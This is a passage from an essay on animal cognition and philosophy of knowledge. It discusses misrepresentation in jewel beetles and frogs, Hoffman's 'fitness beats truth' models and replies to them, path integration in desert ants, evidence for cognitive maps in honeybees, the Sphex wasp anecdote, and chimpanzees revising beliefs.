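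The starch timer clearly combines signals and uses information about more than the present moment. It is doubtful that it chooses flexibly, since it only turns one process up or down. It is also unclear whether the whole organism is involved, because the starch is in grains inside the cells of each leaf. If an experimenter shaded a single leaf for a day and it then used its smaller store more slowly than its neighbours used theirs, that would suggest that each leaf, rather than the plant as a whole, has an estimate of the time until dawn.

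## A beetle that mistakes bottles for mates, and whether success needs truth

The plants misjudged dawn because experimenters had changed the length of their day, but the male Australian jewel beetle makes a comparable mistake in the wild. In September 1981, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were in Dongara, Western Australia, where males were flying a metre or two above the ground, searching for the large, flightless females. Two males landed on a discarded beer bottle and tried to mate with it.

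Gwynne and Rentz then put some bottles out in the open. *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (WGBH, 2013) recounts that two of the bottles attracted males within half an hour, and that the six males that mounted them stayed until the entomologists moved them. One kept trying to mate while ants bit his genitals. Beer was not the attraction, since the bottles had dried out long before. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to the small bumps on it, which reflect light much as a female's pitted wing cases do.

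A simple rule would explain this behaviour: court anything on the ground that is large, brown, shiny and dimpled. Before there were bottles, probably only females fitted that description, so males that followed the rule found mates. A bottle may fit it even better than a female does. Biologists call such an exaggerated trigger a supernormal stimulus. The rule doesn't require legs, and it doesn't make the male give up when the bottle fails to respond.

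### What the beetle gets wrong

We would naturally say that the male mistakes the bottle for a female, but we could also say that he perceives it correctly and is merely unlucky. Some state of his nervous system responds to large, brown, shiny, dimpled things, and the bottle is one of them.

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using a frog, which snaps at small dark things that move across its view, including pellets that an experimenter flicks past it. In a pond these things are nearly always flies, and flies are food, so the frog's behaviour there can't show whether its internal state is about dark dots, flies or food. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues studied the frog's visual system in 1959 and took it to detect accessible bugs. Martínez points out in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019) that, on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, it detects "frog food" instead.

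Millikan argues that what a state represents depends on the parts of the animal that use it. The frog's tongue and stomach respond to the state by catching and digesting something, which helped the frog's ancestors only when that thing was food. The state therefore represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents the pellet as food. Similarly, the male beetle's state represents a female, because courting helped his ancestors only when a female was there.

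Karen Neander argued instead that a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system that produces it has the function of responding to. A fly's food value can't affect a frog's eye, but its size, darkness and motion can, so the frog's sensory state represents a small, dark, moving thing. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore seen it correctly. Error is still possible, because damage to parts of a toad's brain can make it snap at almost anything that moves, even its own limbs.

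Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he doubted that very simple creatures have states with such definite functions. His example was a kind of bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these pull it toward magnetic north and therefore downward, away from oxygen that would harm it. A bar magnet can draw it up into the oxygen. Its magnets could then be said to misrepresent the direction of safe water, or to correctly indicate the magnetic field around them. Dretske thought that learning could settle which description is right. If an animal can recognise a predator by sight, sound or smell, and can learn new signs of it, there is no fixed list of stimuli for its state to indicate. The signs have the predator in common. The beetle's rule seems to have a fixed list, so on this view he may not misrepresent anything.

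The choice between these theories affects how much an animal could know. On Neander's account, the frog could know that something small and dark is moving, and it is nearly always right about that. On Millikan's, it could know that food is there, which is more useful to the frog, but it gets this wrong more often.

All three philosophers have reason to reject another answer, that a state is about whatever triggers it. The beetle's state would then be right about females, bottles and anything else that triggered it, but only because we had adjusted its meaning afterwards. A child who calls every bird "one of those" never misnames a bird, but doesn't know what any of them are. To know that a female is below him, the beetle needs a state that would be wrong if a bottle were there instead. Some human thoughts, such as "I exist", can't be false when someone thinks them, but that is because of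 what they already mean, not because anyone reinterprets them.

### The argument that fitness beats truth

The beetle's rule worked for a long time even though it was a poor guide to what a female is. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, thinks all perception is somewhat like this, including ours. He compares it to a computer desktop, where a blue icon helps someone open a file although the file is neither blue nor in the corner of the screen. Many scientists have held the opposite view, which resembles the third step of Worley's argument. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), a paper from Hoffman's group, quotes the evolutionary theorist Robert Trivers, who expected our senses to give us an accurate view of reality because accuracy helps us find our way around it.

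Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, tried to prove that natural selection favours something else. Hoffman was one of them. In their model, two animals compete for territories. Neither can observe the true state of a territory, w. Each observes only a sensory state, x, that several different world states could have produced. Both animals have the same senses. Both also know how common each world state is, how likely it is to produce each sensory state, and its payoff f(w), meaning how much it contributes to survival and reproduction. They differ only in how they choose:

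- The "truth" animal works out the single most probable world state behind each sensory state. It then chooses the sensory state whose most probable world state has the highest payoff.
- The "fitness-only" animal averages over all the possible world states. It chooses the sensory state with the highest expected payoff, F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w|x).

In their example, there are three kinds of food, and the best is rare. An animal chooses between two foods using sensory signals that don't reliably identify them.

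| Signal | Chance of food worth 20 | Chance of food worth 4 | Chance of food worth 3 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Second | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 6.6 |

The truth animal takes the first signal to mean the food worth 4 and the second to mean the food worth 3, so it chooses the first and gets 5 on average. The fitness-only animal chooses the second and gets 6.6, because one time in five it finds the food worth 20.

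The theorem concerns what happens over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities. Prakash and colleagues conclude that if these are drawn at random, the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates the truth strategy with a probability of at least

(|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of sensory states. In a very large population, a dominant strategy eventually drives the other to extinction. The lower bound is one third for an animal with four sensory states, 80% for one with 11 and 98% for one with 101.

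The fitness-only animal's first choice can't have a lower expected payoff, because by definition the animal chooses the best option. It can fail to dominate only if both strategies favour the same sensory state. With n sensory states, Prakash and colleagues count n ways for this to happen and divide by the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which gives 2/(n − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

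In this count, Prakash and colleagues treat the two favourites as if they were unrelated. They justify this by allowing almost any payoffs, including ones that jump up and down between neighbouring amounts of a resource. Real payoffs are usually smoother. If a pool is good for a frog's eggs, a slightly saltier pool is probably nearly as good. The payoff of the most probable state is then a fair guide to the average payoff of the states around it, so the two strategies tend to agree. If each sensory state could come from only one world state, the two strategies would always agree, however many sensory states there were.

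The theorem is also a weaker objection to truth than its name suggests. The truth animal loses because it acts as if its best guess were certain, which a careful truth-seeker wouldn't do. The fitness-only animal has the same probabilities about the same world and uses all of them. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) therefore examines whether the fitness-only animal itself needs truth. It may not need to represent the world, since natural selection could have built in the expected payoffs, and the beetle's rule may be an example. But built-in payoffs would be useful only if they at least roughly matched the real probabilities.

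Another objection, on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), is that the winning strategy in Hoffman's simulations also represents something correctly, namely payoffs. That seems right, and Millikan's frog, whose state represents food, is a natural example. But an animal that represented only payoffs would know how good things are for it and very little else, which is much less than the accurate picture of reality in Worley's argument.

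### When too little and too much are both harmful

Hoffman's simulations are a better argument than the theorem because they don't require the truthful animal to ignore uncertainty. In these simulations, an animal has fewer sensations than there are amounts of a resource, and its perception counts as truthful if its sensations preserve the order of the amounts. For many resources, both too little and too much are harmful. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog whose eggs die in water that is too fresh or too salty.

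Suppose pools have salt levels from 1 to 11, all equally common, and the payoffs for laying eggs in them are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. A frog can have two sensations and must choose between two pools picked at random. It prefers the sensation with the higher average payoff, and if both pools feel the same, it picks either.

An "ordered" frog has one sensation for levels 1 to 5, where the average payoff is 9.2, and another for levels 6 to 11, where the average is 11. It averages about 10.6 per choice, hardly better than the 10.2 it would get by choosing at random. A "tuned" frog has one sensation for levels 4 to 8, where the average payoff is 17.6, and another for the rest, where the average is 4. It averages about 13.6 per choice, although it can't tell the freshest pool from the saltiest.

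The two frogs' sensations each carry about 0.99 bits of information about the salt. The tuned frog does better because its sensations mark the difference that matters for its eggs. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Less Information Pay?* that an animal can do better even with less information. They examined every way of grouping four equally likely world states into categories, and tested each on three yes-or-no tasks. In one example, a grouping that carries 1 bit lets an animal answer perfectly, while one that carries 1.5 bits lets it answer correctly only 75% of the time.

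Removing distinctions alone never improved the best score. In 135 comparisons, one grouping kept every distinction that another made and added more. The finer grouping's best score was higher in 90 comparisons and equal in the other 45, as one would expect from Good's theorem about free information.

### What changes when the frog also has to eat

Martínez accepts that a perceiver with one task may do best with tuned sensations. In his version of Hoffman's model, an animal chooses among three resources using four ranked signals, and the payoff is highest at an intermediate value. The best ordered strategy earns about 0.48 on average, and the best tuned one about 0.67. Part of the difference arises because the animal must always prefer the highest signal, so an ordered perceiver chooses a black banana over a yellow one. An animal that could see green, yellow and black, and was free to choose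 yellow, would do much better without giving up the order.

His main objection is that the animal in Hoffman's model acts on a single cue. He argues that animals more often have to combine what they perceive with other information, such as a memory or a signal from another sense. His own model, inspired by bark beetles, has two possible responses, each best in a different context. The part of the animal that produces the signal doesn't have enough information to determine which response will be more useful, so the most useful signal is one that is very informative about the outside world. Similarly, a shopper should choose a yellow banana to eat now but a green one to eat next week, so she needs to see the bananas' colour, not just how good they are.

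Berke and colleagues make a related argument about goals. Suppose that the frog also eats fly larvae, and that a pool is worth 20 as a feeding place at salt levels 1 to 5 and nothing at higher levels. The frog always knows whether it is looking for food or for somewhere to lay eggs, but its two sensations stay the same.

| Frog | Laying eggs | Feeding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 10.6 | 14.0 | 12.3 |
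| Tuned for eggs | 13.6 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Choosing at random | 10.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 |

If it does both equally often, the ordered frog now does better.

To see whether natural selection would produce ordered perception, Berke and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 perceivers. There were 11 amounts of a resource, and each perceiver saw every amount as either red or green. In each of 100 rounds, it faced a choice of two to 11 amounts and picked the colour with the higher expected payoff for the current task. Perceivers that collected more had more offspring. Each of a parent's 11 colour assignments had a one in a thousand chance of changing in the offspring. Berke and colleagues left out tasks in which more was always better or always worse, since these would automatically favour ordered perception. For each number of tasks, they ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations.

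With one task, the most common strategy at the end was ordered in only 8% of the simulations, which largely reproduced Hoffman's result. With five tasks it was ordered in 12%, with 200 in more than half, and with 2,000 in 97%. These simulations needed so many tasks because the tasks were drawn at random and many were nearly the same. In further simulations with just two tasks, ordered perception won in 91% of cases when the payoffs overlapped by about half, and in all of them when they overlapped by about a tenth. Fewer than 2% of the possible strategies were ordered, so a favourable starting point does not explain this result.

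Hoffman and Manish Singh had considered perceivers with several goals in 2012. They saw no principled reason why more goals should make perception more accurate, but said the question would stay open until someone had modelled it in detail. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, has since done so. In his model, an animal uses one fixed set of percepts to estimate payoffs for many tasks. If it has the same percept for two world states, its errors depend on how differently those states pay across the tasks:

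σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²]

The average gives more weight to more frequent or more important tasks. For a frog that only lays eggs, the freshest and saltiest pools both score 0, so σ² is 0 and the frog loses nothing by confusing them. If it spends half its time feeding, a task on which the pools differ by 20, σ² is 200. Dalla Riva proves that, if there are enough percepts, the best set separates every pair of states that the tasks distinguish and may merge the rest. He calls this ecological veridicality. With only one task, his result reduces to Hoffman's.

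The proof assumes that the animal has to estimate payoffs accurately, but it can choose well with less. A frog can pick the better pool without knowing how much better it is. Even so, the theorem explains why the simulations came out as they did, and it supports a more limited version of Worley's third step. It is useful to be accurate about the differences that matter to some goal, and an animal with more goals needs to register more of them.

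Change in the environment may favour accuracy too. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, argue that a more realistic model of the environment makes a partly accurate strategy more competitive. Prakash and colleagues had answered a similar objection by saying that their theorem applies separately at each moment, whatever the payoffs are. But that answer doesn't cover an animal whose senses stay the same while the payoffs change.

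Barton Anderson made a different objection in 2015, which Dalla Riva summarises. An animal that perceives only how good its condition is can tell that something is wrong but not in which direction. A thermostat that registered only discomfort couldn't reliably switch the heat on or off when needed. *E. coli* still succeeds by trying a direction and changing course if things get worse, but an animal that can tell too hot from too cold doesn't have to try the wrong thing first.

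These results all depend on how fixed perception is. If the frog's sensations could change with its goal, its perception could be tuned for eggs at one moment and for food at the next. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception is not so flexible. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. They admit that psychologists disagree about how flexible perception is. Human senses may also sacrifice some accuracy for reward. Elhardt reports on an experimental study by Schaffner and colleagues that concluded that human perception relies on codes that maximise fitness.

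Berke and colleagues also allow that Hoffman may be right about animals with few goals, such as a dung beetle dealing with its ball of dung. The male jewel beetle may be another such animal. He probably uses his bottle detector only to find mates, so it has faced little pressure to distinguish females from things that merely look like them.

### Erring on the safe side

A system can also do well while often being wrong, if one kind of error is far more harmful than the other. In Live Science's interview with Gwynne and Rentz, *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, one of them says that an occasional mating mistake does males little harm because sperm takes little effort to produce, whereas reproduction demands much more of females. A male that ignored everything doubtful might miss real females. Rentz adds that ants were dragging males off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay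 around the more attractive bottles, so a bias that had been fairly harmless could now kill the males.

The same reasoning applies to danger. Suppose a mouse hears 1,000 rustles, of which 20 come from owls. Each time it runs away, it loses 1 unit of food and energy, and failing to run from an owl is 100 times as bad.

| Mouse | Owls it runs from | False alarms | Correct responses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
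| Jumpy | 20 | 300 | 70% | 320 |
| Careful | 16 | 4 | 99.2% | 420 |
| Never runs | 0 | 0 | 98% | 2,000 |

The jumpy mouse makes by far the most errors and does best. With these losses, a mouse should run whenever the chance of an owl is above 1%. In general, if a mouse loses c by running, whether or not there is an owl, and a total of m by staying when there is one, it should run when the chance of an owl is above c/m.

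This is a problem for reliability as a test of knowledge. Reliabilism requires a process that is mostly right, but if the jumpy mouse's alarm means "owl", about 94% of its alarms are false. By this standard, the mouse doesn't know an owl is there even when one is, although it has noticed every owl and escaped. The mouse that never runs would pass a test of overall reliability because 98% of its responses are correct, but it has learned nothing about owls.

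One response is that the alarm means only "there may be an owl". This makes nearly all the alarms true but much less informative, and if we weaken the meaning far enough, the alarm can never be wrong. Another response is to assess the mouse's alarms separately from its decisions to ignore a rustle. The jumpy mouse ignores 680 rustles, none of them made by an owl, so it might know when it is safe even if it doesn't know when it is in danger.

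Reliability also depends on the surroundings. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of barn façades. The driver seems not to know that it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. A male jewel beetle that finds a real female beside a road littered with bottles is in the same position. Before there were bottles, a male using the same rule to find females might have been reliable.

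Millikan's theory doesn't require representations to be reliable. A state can have the function of indicating owls even if most alarms were false, as long as it indicated them often enough, and with enough benefit, for natural selection to preserve it. So the mouse's alarm can correctly represent an owl on a particular night without being knowledge by the reliabilist's standard.

The mouse might still know something if its estimate of danger is separate from its decision to run. It could accurately represent a 5% chance of an owl and run anyway, as a person can carry an umbrella without believing that it will rain. Its running would then not reliably show what it believes. An experimenter could test for a separate estimate by giving the mouse more to lose by running, for example by putting better food where it is feeding. A mouse with a separate estimate should stay through the less threatening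 rustles and still run from the most threatening ones. If it ran from exactly the same sounds as before, there would be little reason to think it had an estimate apart from the impulse to run.

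## How desert ants and honeybees find the way

A mouse may have an estimate of danger that is separate from its impulse to run. Similarly, a desert ant heading home may have an estimate of where its nest is, or it may have only an impulse to walk a certain distance in a certain direction. The best-studied desert ant, *Cataglyphis fortis*, lives on North African salt pans with almost no landmarks. A forager may wander more than a hundred metres from the nest, but when it finds food it runs back in a nearly straight line instead of retracing its path.

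### Adding up a journey

The desert ant finds its way by path integration, which means keeping a running record of its distance and direction from where it started. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* (2020) explains that the ant needs to know the direction and length of each stretch of the journey. It gets the direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and the length mainly from its own strides.

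If stretch i has length dᵢ and compass bearing θᵢ, measured clockwise from north, then the ant's distances east (x) and north (y) of the nest are

x = Σ dᵢ sin θᵢ and y = Σ dᵢ cos θᵢ

and the straight-line distance home is √(x² + y²). Suppose an ant walks 50 metres north, 30 metres east and 10 metres south, and then finds a dead fly.

| After walking | Metres east of nest | Metres north of nest | Metres from nest |
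|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m north | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 m east | 30 | 50 | 58.3 |
| 10 m south | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The nest is now 30 metres to the west and 40 metres to the south, so the ant should run 50 metres, about 37° west of due south. Biologists call this distance and direction the home vector. The ant has walked 90 metres, but it needs to remember only the two running totals, however long the journey gets. Its brain probably doesn't do trigonometry. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) describe ring-shaped networks of neurons that could keep the same kind of record, in a region of the insect brain called the central complex.

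### The right vector from the wrong place

If someone carries this ant 100 metres east before it sets off, path integration predicts that it will run the same 50 metres in the same direction and end up 100 metres east of the nest. Displaced ants do behave like this, even when home is in front of them. According to Voegeli and colleagues, an ant carried from the food straight to the nest entrance hurries away in the direction that would have led home from the food, despite the smell of the nest, the small landmarks around it and the nestmates rushing in and out. Its record resets to zero only once it is inside the nest. Until then its home vector misrepresents where the nest is, and the ant doesn't use the evidence around it to correct the error.

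Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (*The Ant Odometer*, 2006) changed the length of desert ants' legs to find out how the ants measure distance. The ants had learned to walk 10 metres along a straight channel from their nest to a feeder. The researchers caught them at the feeder, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, and cut the legs of others down to stumps. They then released the ants with food in a longer, parallel channel. Ants with normal legs walked about 10.2 metres before they began searching for the nest. Ants on stilts walked 15.3 metres, and ants on stumps walked 5.75 metres.

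The ants had measured the outward journey on their original legs, and the same number of strides now covered a different distance. When they later walked from the nest to the feeder again on their altered legs, the error almost disappeared. Ants on stilts then searched for home at 10.55 metres and ants on stumps at 10.25. Their strides were still unusually long or short, but they were now the same length in both directions. An ant can therefore find home without measuring the distance accurately, as long as it measures both journeys the same way.

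Stride length doesn't fully explain why ants on stilts walk too far on the journey home and ants on stumps stop short. The strides recorded in high-speed films predicted that stilts would lengthen the journey by about 32% and stumps would shorten it by about 28%, but the actual changes were 50% and 44%. The ants may also have used the apparent motion of the ground, which looks slower from higher up, but earlier experiments suggest that this contributes little.

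### Whether the ant knows where home is

We could describe the home vector as an instruction, such as "walk 50 metres on this bearing". An ant can carry out an instruction well or badly, but the instruction is neither true nor false. A displaced ant that follows it is then doing what it should and is just unlucky. We could also describe the vector as a statement that the nest is 50 metres away on that bearing, which is false if someone has moved the ant.

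The philosophical paper *Animal navigation without mental representation* treats path integration as one of several skills, along with following a familiar route. A person can walk a familiar route while thinking about dinner, without knowing that she is on it. Perhaps the ant has this kind of skill but no information about where anything is.

The ant's behaviour at the end of its run makes this less likely. If it doesn't find the nest, it turns sharply and searches back and forth around the place where the nest should be. It searches more widely after a longer journey, when its vector is likely to be less accurate. An added instruction to search, with a rule for how widely, could explain this, but it is simpler to say that the ant has an estimate of where the nest is.

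The ant also stores its homeward vector in long-term memory and can follow it in reverse to return to the food, sometimes several days later. An instruction to walk south-west to the nest would not by itself get the ant back to food in the north-east.

However, the ant is poor at revising what it has stored. Voegeli and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers repeatedly carried ants from the food to a nearby release point, from which the ants could get home only by a curved route. Even after dozens of trips, the ants never learned to head directly from the release point to the nest. They did adjust their home vector, but the vector they used to find the food shifted by the same angle. They seem unable to learn that the journey out and the journey home follow different lines.

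### A new route from old vectors

Flexibility matters here because an animal can follow a single vector without having any broader picture of its surroundings. A vector from the nest to some food helps an ant travel between those two places, but an ant that followed it from anywhere else would get lost. A map would let the ant travel between any two places on it, including by routes it had never taken. Six places form 15 pairs, so an animal that learned each route separately would have to learn 15 routes, whereas a map needs only six positions.

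The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" for a map-like representation of space in an animal's brain. According to the review *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* (2024), most investigators agree that such a map must at least represent several locations in one coordinate system, so that the animal can work out paths between any two points. Researchers have usually taken an animal's use of a new shortcut as the clearest sign that it has a cognitive map.

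Voegeli and colleagues found that ants can take a shortcut they have never used before without a map. They trained ants to visit two feeders, A at 4.5 metres from the nest and B at 5.7 metres, in separate channels set 45° apart. The channel walls hid every landmark but left a strip of sky visible. When a trained ant next went to A, the food was gone, and a new channel led off in both directions, one of them toward B. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side, which would happen less than 1% of the time if they had no preference. Ants trained only at A showed no preference, as eight made their first turn on one side and nine on the other.

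If A is due north of the nest and B is to the north-east, B is about 4.03 metres east and 4.03 metres north of the nest. An ant at A has running totals of 0 metres east and 4.5 metres north. Voegeli and colleagues suggest that it retrieves its stored vector for B and walks in whatever direction brings its running totals closer to that vector, until the two match, so it need not calculate the route from A to B. The walk is about 4.1 metres long, along a line the ant has never taken.

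The study's best evidence that the ants used vectors is that they made the errors that using vectors would produce. Seeing only a narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. When the distortion should have made B seem nearer to A than it was, the ants searched too near, and when it should have made B seem further away, they searched too far.

So the ant's information is more flexible than a single vector, and its stored vectors are in effect the coordinates of places around the nest. But it seems unable to find its own position on those coordinates by looking around. An experimenter could test this by teaching ants the landmarks at A and B, carrying an ant from the nest to A, and seeing whether it walked directly to B. Its running totals would still be zero, so it would have to recognise A and know where B was relative to A. Preliminary experiments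 of this kind with *Cataglyphis* have not found this ability.

### Whether honeybees have a map

Honeybees seem to do better than desert ants when experimenters move them. In the usual test, the experimenter catches a bee as it leaves a feeder for the hive, carries it in a dark box to another part of its home range, and tracks its flight by radar. The bee first follows the vector that would have taken it home from the feeder, as the ant does. It then searches, changing direction many times. Finally it flies straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive, sometimes over several hundred metres and from places where it can see neither. *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory* (2005) argued that bees therefore meet two criteria for such a memory, since they can set a course from anywhere in a familiar area and choose between at least two goals.

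In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) built an artificial neural network to show that simpler memories might produce such behaviour. It combines path integration with a set of separate memories of landmarks, and a motivation network influences which of them is active. The network has information about its position, but only its path integrator can use it. In one version of this idea, a lost bee recognises two landmarks, recalls the home vector it has stored with each, and flies the average of the two vectors.

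Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues tested that version in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (2014). Bees use the sun to set the direction of a stored vector, and an internal clock to allow for the sun's movement. Six hours of general anaesthetic slows or stops the clock. If a bee's clock is at nine in the morning when the time is three in the afternoon, the bee treats the sun as being in the south-east when it is in the south-west. When the bee tries to fly north, it therefore goes roughly east.

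Cheeseman and colleagues released bees in open country where the skyline was too low for bees to make out. The anaesthetised bees set off about 60° clockwise of the untreated ones, as expected. If they had then relied on other vectors tied to the sun, their later flights should have gone wrong too. But 19 of the 24 got home, compared with 11 of the 13 untreated bees, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took.

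This is good evidence against a large effect on homing but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers calculated that the data favoured no effect by about 3.5 to 1 over an effect of anywhere from zero to severe. Compared with an effect that reduced the proportion getting home by at most 20%, the data favoured no effect by only 1.05 to 1.

Critics objected mainly that the study had considered only one alternative to a map. Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, pointed out that insects can steer without a compass by turning until the scene best matches one they remember. Using a virtual model of the site, they found that at two of the release points, the view that best matched one from the feeder toward the hive faced close to the direction of the hive. They also suggested that the anaesthetic had erased the home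 vector instead of rotating it, since the shifted direction happened to point toward the feeder.

The first objection shows that "proves" was too strong. But the two release points in the model came from a second experiment, in which a row of bushes was plainly visible. In the open field, the bees would have had to match patterns on the ground, which the model left out. In *Reply to Cheung et al* (2014), Cheeseman and colleagues called the map "the best interpretation" of the data, a claim that is easier to defend than "proves".

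### Bees that had only been told

Bees that have followed a dance provide a harder test for the critics. A forager that has found food dances on the comb, and the angle and duration of her movements indicate the food's direction and distance. The neurobiologist Randolf Menzel's review *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023) describes an experiment he did with Wang and other colleagues. They caught bees that had followed a dance for food 388 metres from the hive, and released them at five other sites. If the bees had learned only a direction and distance to fly, they would have flown that course from the release site and searched in the wrong place. They first flew roughly in the direction the dance indicated, but their searches then tended toward the real location of the food.

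These bees had never found food there, so they couldn't have been matching a remembered view of the feeder. If a bee is 300 metres east of the hive and the food is 388 metres north of it, she has to fly about 490 metres north-west. To work this out, she has to combine her own position with the food's location, which she learned from the dance. In Cruse and Wehner's network, only the path integrator has information about position, and a bee in a dark box can't update hers.

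A simpler explanation, still to be excluded, is that a bee could fly toward the food without knowing where it is. East of the hive, she might be drawn west by familiar views that lead home and north by the direction she learned from the dance, and a course between the two would take her toward the food. But she would have no reason to stop there, so the crucial evidence is whether bees released at different sites concentrate their searches around the food or only drift toward it.

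Other evidence is less decisive. *Navigation outside of the box* (2014) describes radar studies in which bees flew directly between a feeder they had learned and one they knew only from a dance, but an ant-like system with two stored vectors could do this too. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can keep several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. Such a system would fall between the ant's vectors and a full map.

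A recent outdoor study helps to show how accurate bees' information is. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025), Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues trained bees to find food at the end of a 12.4-metre tunnel. They then caught bees leaving the hive and sent them through a different tunnel, which forced them to fly two metres at an angle to their intended course. When the bees came out, they turned, on average, toward where the food would have been. Bees that had only followed a dance did the same, though individual directions varied widely in both groups.

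As with the displaced ant, the question is whether the bee is following a direction or heading for a location. After a detour at 45°, a bee that only wanted to resume her compass direction should turn by 45°, while one heading for the food's location should turn by 52°. There was too much variation to detect this 7° difference. A few foragers that flew several different detours seemed to converge on one spot, which suggests they were heading for a location, but Hadjitofi and colleagues say they would need more examples to be sure.

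Bees fly much more precisely with landmarks. In 2026 a team at the University of Freiburg used a drone to record 255 flights over about 120 metres of farmland. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Track Bees in 3D and Discover Remarkable Secret Navigation Skills*, each bee had its own route and often flew within a few centimetres of its earlier paths. The bees were most precise near a tree and least precise over a uniform field of corn. Even over the corn they strayed by only a few degrees, whereas the direction a bee signals when it dances for food about 100 metres away can be wrong by around 30°. But a bee could repeat a familiar route this precisely by remembering views along it, so the result does not favour the idea that bees use a mental map.

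Honeybees can probably find their way to more than one goal after someone has moved them, which desert ants seem unable to do. Researchers haven't settled whether the bees use a single map. But on Stalnaker's account, knowledge depends less on the format of the information than on what it can guide, and by that standard bees know more than ants about where things are.

### The wasp that repeated herself

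If flexibility is a mark of knowledge, mindless repetition should count as evidence against knowledge. The standard example is *Sphex*, a digger wasp that stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets for her young. She leaves a cricket at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version, an experimenter did this forty times and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

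*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces this anecdote through the literature. Daniel Dennett used it repeatedly for thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Both took the anecdote from a popular 1963 book about the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. His probable source was an encyclopaedic work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, but he left out its report, in the same paragraph, that an American *Sphex* eventually dragged her prey straight in.

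The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who first reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also found exceptions. In another colony of the same species, the wasps took their crickets straight inside after two or three attempts. The American wasp that George and Elizabeth Peckham studied did so on the fifth try one day and after seven repetitions on another. In the 1950s Walter Teschner found that wasps of a related species repeated the routine only three or four times.

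In 1985, Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to 15 different positions each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke the pattern by pulling the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Keijzer is right that wasps do not usually repeat the inspection endlessly, but 12 of 31 is still a large share.

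The repetition may also have a practical purpose. Brockmann argued that prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards from the wrong position, and Teschner noted that some wasps go inside to turn around. A wasp that goes in again may therefore be getting into position, so her behaviour does not necessarily show that she has forgotten the last inspection.

Keijzer suggests that people kept telling the story partly because both sides in the debate about minds could use it. Fabre thought it showed that insects lack anything like a human mind, while Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human intelligence might be mechanical too. People may also stop seeing an animal as an agent once an experimenter appears to control it completely. In 2007 the philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used the wasp to illustrate rigid behaviour, but admitted in a footnote that recent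 work had cast doubt on the example.

We also can't infer much about a digger wasp's other abilities from her failure in this one test. Around 1940 Gerard Baerends and his future wife studied *Ammophila*, a digger wasp that looks after several nests at once and stocks each with caterpillars over several days. When they moved a caterpillar away from the entrance, a wasp might repeat her routine up to twenty times. But when they changed the number of caterpillars inside an artificial nest before her inspection, she adjusted how many more she brought. A single visit could guide her for the rest of that day and even the next.

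## Chimpanzees that revise beliefs, and whether knowledge needs reasons

An *Ammophila* wasp that has looked inside her nest changes how many caterpillars she brings, but she doesn't have to weigh that inspection against anything else. Evidence is often less conclusive, so a careful person compares new evidence with old and drops a belief if its support turns out to be worthless. Many philosophers have thought that only people can do this. In October 2025, Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported in *Science* five experiments testing for this ability in chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda.

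### Weighing one clue against another

In the first two experiments, the researchers hid food in one of two boxes, gave a chimpanzee a clue and let it choose. They then gave it a clue in favour of the other box and let it choose again. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the procedure. In the first experiment, the weaker clue was a rattle when the experimenter shook a box, and the stronger was a view of the food through a glass pane. In the second, the weaker clue was traces of food behind a box, and the stronger was the rattle. The weaker clue came first in some trials and second in others. In other trials, the chimpanzee got only one clue and one choice, and received whatever was in the box it chose, so it had a reason to take every first choice seriously.

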